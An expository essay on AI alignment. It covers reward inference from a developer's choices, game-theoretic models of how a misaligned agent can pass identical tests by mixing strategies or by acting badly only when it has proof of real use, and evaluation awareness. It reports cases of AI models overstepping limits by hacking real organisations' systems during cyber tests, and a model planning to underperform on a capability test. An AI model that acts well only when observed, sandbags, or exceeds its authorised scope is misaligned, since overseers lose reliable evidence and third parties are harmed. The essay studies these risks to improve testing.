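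The developers in Lavaland were simulated, but *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reports later experiments with people. In one, 30 people designed rewards for five grid maps. They wrote either one reward that had to work on all five maps or a separate reward for each, which the inference then combined. Separate rewards took less time to write, were rated easier to write (an average of 5.49 out of 7, compared with 2.35), and led to better routes on 100 new maps. A study of a simulated robot arm with 60 people had similar results. So people's choices can be more useful when the system interprets each one in the setting for which they made it.

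The cooperative argument therefore supports trusting the trained behaviour in situations the developer considered and being cautious in others. In the warehouse, the developer watched the robot and corrected its mistakes, so its behaviour there reflects what the developer wants. The developer didn't consider lava, so their approval doesn't cover the robot's behaviour around it, even if the trained system is confident.

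### What the developer did not foresee

One could object that a missing example is evidence too. If lava were dangerous, a careful developer would have put some in the training data, so perhaps its absence means that it is safe. Suppose that a developer who thinks of lava includes it 90% of the time if it is harmful and 50% of the time if it is harmless, while one who doesn't think of it never includes it. Starting from even odds that lava is harmful, the result depends on how likely the developer was to think of it:

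| Chance that the developer thought of lava | Probability that lava is harmful, given none in training | Average cost of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 42% | 4.2 |
| 0% | 50% | 5.0 |

If the detour carries a penalty of 2, the robot should cross only if the developer almost certainly thought of lava. Lava's absence from the training data is evidence that they didn't. In the middle row, it lowers the probability that they did from 50% to 23%. A system that assumes its developer foresaw everything will treat whatever the developer overlooked as permitted.

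Even a developer with excellent foresight doesn't control what users do. A company might train a model to summarise news articles, then find that people are using it on their medical records. The training data are still good evidence of what the company intended, but no longer of how people use the model. Developers also sometimes deliberately put a system in situations unlike normal use, such as when they are testing one that may be misaligned.

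Law can strengthen the link between training data and intended use. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must also take into account the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends the system to be used, to the extent that the intended purpose requires. These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Once the duties apply, a system's training data should be better evidence of its intended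 setting, though not of uses the provider never intended.

### Errors in the model of the human

How much a system should infer from a developer's choices depends on how the developer made them. Milli and Dragan distinguish a literal human, who does what earns the most reward, from a pedagogic human, who chooses actions to teach the robot. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether it may walk on grass, and watches a person who can take a path over grass or an equally good one on pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either path, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the person takes the pavement, a robot that starts from even odds and assumes a literal human concludes there is a one in three chance that grass is allowed, while a robot that assumes a pedagogic human concludes that grass is forbidden.

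Either robot can be wrong about the person, and Milli and Dragan prove which mistake is safer. Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal human and the robot that assumes one, H₁ and R₁ the pedagogic human and the robot that assumes one, and U the payoff they share. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second holds because a pedagogic human does at least as well with R₀ as a literal one does, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀. Interpreting a teacher's behaviour literally is therefore never worse than interpreting someone's behaviour as teaching when it wasn't.

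They also tested the robots on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through grids of tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a points penalty, and the robots had to infer which colours were safe. Some people earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic one even when people were trying to teach. Only 70% of the people trying to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations, that mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot, but it explained only part of the gap, so people evidently departed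 from the model in other, unidentified ways.

This favours reading a training example simply as showing what the developer wanted in that situation. A system that looks for meaning in what the developer left out relies on a more fragile assumption. The experiment used small grids and only one model of teaching, so a better model might still help. However, Milli and Dragan warn that a model that predicts people's actions more accurately can be worse for inferring what they want.

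*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small error in the model of the human can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions are continuous, for any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The construction is contrived, because this human departs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

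They also prove a reassuring result:

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(π* ‖ π̃) ]

Here θ* and θ̃ are the parameters of the true and inferred rewards, π* is how the person really acts, and π̃ is how the robot assumes they act. The expectation on the right averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π* and π̃ over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the probabilities of actions depend on the reward. Halving this average divergence halves the limit on the error. The result requires a smoothness condition (strong log-concavity). This condition rules out the contrived human, but it also fails in some simple navigation problems. The inferred reward became more accurate as the model of the human improved, both in simulations of short-sighted and overconfident people and in a moon-landing game with data from ten players.

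The bound doesn't help in the lava case, though, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one true reward, while the lava data fit several equally well. They also measure the error in the reward's parameters, not the harm it does, and point out that a small error can cause a large loss in some new environments. Improving the model of the human makes the inference more reliable where the developer's choices are informative, but it can't supply information those choices don't contain.

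### When the person does not know the answer

Assistance games usually assume that the human knows the true reward and only has to communicate it. The essay *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known* argues that this assumption is harmless in many circumstances but disastrous if pushed to the extreme. In its example, an AI asks a person what they really want, and the person answers "money" and confirms it when asked. An AI that assumes people know their true reward has no reason to look further, so it maximises money.

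The essay instead suggests that people have a collection of partial preferences, which are clear only in ordinary situations, and that they would have to work out their true reward from these. The AI would then ask about cases where money is separated from the things people associate with it, such as being rich but despised and unable to buy anything, and the person's answer might be new even to them.

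A developer's training data have the same weakness, because they record judgements about ordinary situations, where several things the developer values usually go together. The developer may never have decided which matters most when they conflict. Inverse reward design would still leave the robot uncertain in such a case, which is better than false confidence. But the developer may have no settled answer, so asking them would help only if they then thought the question through.

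## When a system cannot tell a test from real use

Every released system goes through the shift from being tested to being used, though most other distribution shifts can be avoided with luck or effort. This shift does no harm in itself to the camera's classifier, which gives the same answer to the same image whether or not anyone is checking. But a system that can recognise a test and reason about its consequences may behave well in tests and differently in use. Its test results would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment, even if the tests matched deployment in every other way. Unlike in the cooperative games between developer and robot, the developer here doesn't know whether the system wants the same thing they do.

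A system can behave differently in tests than in real use without having anything like human intentions. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode during them. They argue that if an AI system acts strategically, can distinguish tests from use and cares only about what happens in use, its behaviour in tests is no evidence of how it will behave in use. One remedy is to make tests and real tasks look the same to the system.

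### A game of identical tests

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, model this remedy as a game between a developer and an AI agent. The agent is either aligned or misaligned, and the developer knows only the probability π that it is misaligned. The task can be done in a good way or a bad way. If the developer deploys the agent, the payoffs are:

| | Good action | Bad action |
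|---|---|---|
| Developer | G | −1 |
| Aligned agent | G | −1 |
| Misaligned agent | −1 | R |

If the developer doesn't deploy the agent, everyone gets 0. G is the benefit of the good action relative to the harm of the bad one, and R is what a misaligned agent gains from the bad action. The −1 in the bottom row is a pessimistic assumption, under which a misaligned agent would rather never be deployed than do the task properly. The developer can't punish the agent or restrict its options. The game runs as follows:

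1. The developer chooses a number of tests, N, and a rule for which results lead to deployment.
2. The agent takes the tests, each of which looks exactly like the real task.
3. Between tests, the agent loses all memory of what it has done. The developer can arrange this by running separate copies or by restoring the agent to the same starting state.
4. If the results satisfy the rule, the developer deploys the agent, which then faces the task for real.

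The agent knows these rules but never knows which stage it has reached, a condition game theorists call imperfect recall. It therefore can't plan to behave well N times and badly once. It can only choose a single probability p of taking the good action, which applies on every occasion. If the agent could tell the stages apart, both types would pass every test, so the tests couldn't distinguish them.

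### Screening and disciplining

Suppose the developer deploys the agent only if it takes the good action in every test. An aligned agent always does. A misaligned agent that always took the good action would be deployed and get −1, while one that never did would fail and get 0. It can do better by mixing the two. It passes with probability p^N and then expects R(1 − p) − p, so its expected payoff is

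p^N · [R − (R + 1)p]

which is highest at

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

With R = 3, this is 3N / (4(N + 1)). The figures below are calculated from that formula and do not appear in the paper. The last column assumes the agent had a 50% chance of being misaligned before the tests.

| Tests | Chance of the good action each time | Chance that a misaligned agent passes every test | Chance that an agent that passed is misaligned |
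|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 27% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 9.5% | 9% |
| 20 | 71.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Tests catch most misaligned agents before deployment, which Chen and colleagues call the screening effect. They also make any misaligned agent that gets through behave better, which is the disciplining effect. After five tests, such an agent would take the good action 62.5% of the time in real use, because it can't tell that the tests are over. Adding tests makes it behave better in each one, but Chen and colleagues prove that its chance of passing them all still falls. It never takes the good action more than R/(R + 1) of the time, or 75% here, because above that rate, deployment would have a negative expected payoff for it.

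Whether the developer should aim for screening or disciplining depends on G and R. Deploying a misaligned agent benefits the developer only if the agent takes the good action more than 1/(G + 1) of the time, and benefits the agent only if it does so less than R/(R + 1) of the time. No rate benefits both when R/(R + 1) ≤ 1/(G + 1), which simplifies to

R ≤ 1/G

Suppose again that R is 3. If G is 0.25, the developer needs a rate above 80% and the agent will accept at most 75%, so the best outcome is to deploy aligned agents and reject all others. The developer's expected payoff is then (1 − π)G, which it can approach by running many tests.

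If G is 1, any rate of good actions between 50% and 75% benefits both the developer and the misaligned agent. The developer can then set a cutoff slightly below 75%, run many tests, and deploy any agent whose share of good actions meets it. A misaligned agent will aim just above the cutoff, almost always pass, and take the good action about 75% of the time in use. With π at 50%, the developer's expected payoff approaches 0.75, compared with 0.5 for perfect screening, but the developer would knowingly deploy agents that misbehave about a quarter of the time. G measures the benefit against the harm, so it is tiny when a bad action would be a catastrophe. In that case, the condition R ≤ 1/G will usually hold and the developer will aim for screening.

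An example from Kovařík and colleagues shows how much an agent's reasoning can matter. A company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned, then uses it 10,000 times. If a misaligned assistant planted a security flaw in a fixed 1% of tasks, a clean record would reduce the odds that it was misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. If it instead chooses its own rate, and regards writing secure code as no worse than never being deployed, it will plant a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing all the tests and, if deployed, will plant about 10 flaws on average. By Bayes' rule, an assistant that passed would still have a 27% chance of being misaligned. Kokotajlo's objection to random checks used a similarly rare failure, but here the agent chooses the rate.

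In this version, more tests wouldn't lower the assistant's chance of passing, which would stay near 1/e (about 37%) because the assistant would plant flaws less often. The near-perfect screening in the first game depends on a misaligned agent actively disliking the good action.

### Promises and memory

The payoff of 0.75 requires the developer to stick to the announced rule. If a misaligned agent took the good action 75% of the time, the developer would gain by deploying it whatever the test results. An agent that foresaw this would have no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues show that without a binding commitment, the rate at which the agent takes the good action settles at 1/(G + 1), where the developer is indifferent about deploying it. With G = 1 and R = 3, that rate is 50%, and two tests are enough to produce it. The developer's payoff can't exceed (1 − π)G, the same as for perfect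 screening. Screening still works without a commitment because a developer who wants to reject misaligned agents has no reason to ignore a failed test.

A developer could also let the agent remember its tests but randomize how many there are. Suppose there are between 0 and 99 tests, with every number equally likely. When screening is the aim, a misaligned agent's best plan is to take the bad action at the first opportunity, which is a test 99% of the time. But this method needs commitment even for screening, because 1% of the time the developer has to deploy an agent without testing it. An agent that has completed 99 tests also knows that the next task is real. A developer who can back out won't deploy the agent at that point, unless they would have trusted it without any tests. Chen and colleagues prove that, without commitment, tests that the agent remembers don't help the developer.

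### When the agent has some information

Tests that exactly match real use are hard to build, so an agent will often have some evidence of whether it is being tested. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will still catch almost every misaligned agent if every observation the agent might make in real use also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. But this may take many tests. An agent that misbehaves only when a 99% accurate signal indicates real use would have a 37% chance of passing all of 100 tests.

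The result fails if the agent sometimes has proof that a task is real. Suppose it gets such proof with probability q once deployed. It could take the good action in every test and whenever it is unsure, and the bad action only when it has proof. With R = 3, its expected payoff from deployment is

3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1

which is positive when q is above 25%. It can then pass any number of tests and still do harm in use. Below 25%, waiting for proof doesn't pay, so the agent has to take the bad action in some uncertain cases, and enough tests will catch it. Kovařík and colleagues use this version of the game to warn that adding more tests is sometimes no help at all.

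Chen and colleagues also point out that evaluators may fail to recognise a bad action. A misaligned agent could then act in ways that are somewhat harmful but look innocent, and no number of passed tests would rule that out. They think the method suits tasks that developers can both simulate realistically and judge accurately, such as proving a mathematical conjecture. Long-term projects are harder to simulate and judge. Repeatedly testing future AI systems with altered memories might also be unethical if those systems have interests that matter morally.

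It isn't clear whether realistic tests will become easier or harder to build, because more capable AI systems will help to write them but will also be better at recognising them. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge the view that testing will eventually fail for very advanced systems and that it creates a false sense of safety, but they consider the evidence far from conclusive.

### The absent-minded driver

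The game builds on a puzzle that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. A driver going home at night must take the second exit from a motorway. The first leads to a dangerous area, and beyond the second there is only a motel. The exits look the same, and the driver knows that on reaching one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. Home is worth 4, the motel 1 and the dangerous area 0. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

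4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest when p is 2/3.

The driver's problem is the testing game with a single test. Driving on is the good action, the first exit is the test and the second is real use. The only difference is that driving on twice earns 1 instead of −1, so the driver resembles a less severely misaligned agent that would rather do the task properly than not be deployed. Chen and colleagues show that enough tests can make such an agent behave perfectly. Three tests would be enough with the driver's payoffs.

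The paradox arises when the driver reaches an exit. He always reaches the first and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so he might put the chance that this is the first at 1/(1 + 2/3) = 60%. If he recalculates the best p for this exit and any later one, he gets 1/3. He would therefore abandon a plan that was the best when he made it, even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect.

One solution is for the driver to decide only what to do at his present exit, assuming that he follows the plan at the other. Driving on is then worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Since neither choice is better, he has no reason to depart from the plan. Chen and colleagues assume that a misaligned agent reasons consistently over time. An agent that kept revising its plan might not behave as their formulas predict.

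### Agents that may be simulated

Uncertainty about being in a test can also change which action is rational. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explores this with Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box that visibly holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Under causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects, the agent should take both boxes, because their contents are already fixed.

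But perhaps the predictor made its prediction by simulating the agent, and the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. If it is, its choice determines what goes into the closed box. With a 50% credence in each possibility, taking only the closed box is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Any credence above 1 in 1,001 would lead to the same choice. In the testing game, the agent's choice in a test likewise determines whether the developer deploys it. So an agent that cares only about real consequences can have a reason to behave well when it might be in a test.

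Philosophers disagree about how to set that credence. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin and runs a simulation only on tails. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and divide it equally between the real agent and the simulation, so the chance of being simulated is 1/4. "Thirders" count how many times the agent should expect to face the choice. In two tosses, there is on average one real choice after heads, one real choice after tails and one simulated choice, so the chance of being simulated is 1/3. The driver's 60% came from the same kind of counting.

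Cooper and colleagues show that such beliefs can make causal reasoning compatible, at least approximately, with the policy the agent would have chosen in advance, when the prediction depends smoothly on the agent's policy. When the prediction can jump suddenly, there are problems for which no reasonable way of setting the credence always works. Even when causal reasoning is compatible with the policy chosen in advance, it may also permit worse policies.

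### A system that means well

The aligned agent in the testing game never has to identify which stage it is in, because the good action is right in both. A real system with good aims might still conclude that a situation looks like training, so nothing is at stake and a normally harmful action is fine. The default of trust doesn't justify this conclusion, because even a close resemblance between deployment and training doesn't show that the present task is training.

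The costs of the two mistakes are very unequal. Suppose an action would do harm worth 10,000 if the situation were real, and holding back would waste an evaluation worth 1 if it weren't. If t is the probability that the situation is a test, acting is better only when

t × 1 > (1 − t) × 10,000

so the system would have to be more than 99.99% sure. At 99%, acting has an expected harm of 100 and saves an expected 0.99.

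However, developers run some tests to find out how much harm a model could do, and a model that refused to attack a practice target would seem less dangerous than it is. Its developer might then release it with weak safeguards. This is a reason to tell the model exactly what it may do. If the evaluators have set up a target and authorised an attack on it, the model can go ahead without deciding whether the surroundings are simulated. Anything outside that permission should stay off limits, even if it looks artificial.

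### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues measured it in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, reports that the nine leading models in that study had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, where 0.5 is chance. These figures may be too low, since *EvalDetectBench* also reports that using one fixed set of questions for every model can understate AUROC by up to 0.08.

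A high score doesn't make it safe for a model to act on its belief that it is being tested. A model with a score of 0.95 might, for instance, identify 88% of tests correctly and mistake 12% of real tasks for tests. If one task in 100 is a test, then in every 100 tasks the model will, on average, correctly identify 0.88 tests and mistake 11.88 real tasks for tests. Only 7% of the tasks it takes for tests will be tests.

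These measurements show whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not how often it considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. *EvalDetectBench* doesn't measure this because the methods for doing so are still immature. Counting how often models mention being tested gives only a lower bound on how often they consider it. In one 2025 study cited by the benchmark, models without a separate reasoning stage mentioned it less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour didn't clearly suggest that they were unaware of being tested.

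*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares what models say about being tested with what they represent internally. Every model it examined distinguished evaluation from deployment somewhere in its layers. The paper also cites evidence that awareness increases with model size, so the problem is unlikely to go away by itself. It describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

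### Real targets taken for part of a test

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models made the more dangerous mistake of treating real systems as part of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration gave the models access anyway, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which confirmed a fourth incident, from January, and found no others as serious.

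The models interpreted their surroundings differently:

| Model | What it took its surroundings to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | The system it found was part of the exercise | Carried on until it reached its usage limit |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company was the intended target | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Possibly the real internet at first, then a simulation | Carried on and never reconsidered |
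| Internal research model | A simulation for most of the run | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Opus 4.7's runs show that recognising that a situation is real isn't enough. In two of the four runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 first noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. It published software that ran on 15 real systems.

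The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its assigned task impossible and tried to quit eight times, but the setup didn't let it, and an option to abstain gives no protection if it doesn't work. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model considered that the system might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it described the system as a purpose-built target 79% of the time and as a real machine within the exercise the other 21%, and never suggested that the system belonged to an unrelated victim.

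Anthropic's explanation of the incidents has changed. In July, the company considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had, "arguably reasonably", believed what they were told. A LessWrong post, *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, objected that people should be more careful when describing the beliefs of a model engaged in motivated reasoning. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that in September the company described the motivated reasoning as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified the models' actions.

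The revised account fits Mythos 5 better. Concluding that nothing is real can help a model finish its task, so that conclusion should get less weight than the model's general accuracy at recognising tests would suggest. The false instructions mattered too, and Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the problem. But misconfigured access can't explain every case, because Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose.

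The internal model's decision to stop supports only limited conclusions. Anthropic cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison, and the model had already broken into a real system before it stopped.

### Acting alike when tested

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not anyone is testing or observing it. The company applied a similar standard to Mythos 5 in its July account, judging that the model's conduct fell short of ideal whatever it believed about its environment. In the same account, Anthropic says it most wants to see a model recognise that a target is real and stop without being asked. This last standard is weaker, because a model that never recognises the target as real can do any amount of harm without violating it.

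A model can also behave well in a test for the wrong reason. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Claude 3.7 read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment and planned to give some wrong answers. It then decided that this was probably a test of its ethics and answered correctly. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have recorded a pass, but the model might not have been honest if it had thought the situation was real.

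Training a model to act consistently raises the same difficulty, because developers reward consistency in training and confirm it in tests. The model could learn to be consistent only when a check seems likely, which would be a form of goal misgeneralization. Developers can look for this by comparing test results with random checks of the model's behaviour in real use, where there is no separate test for it to recognise.
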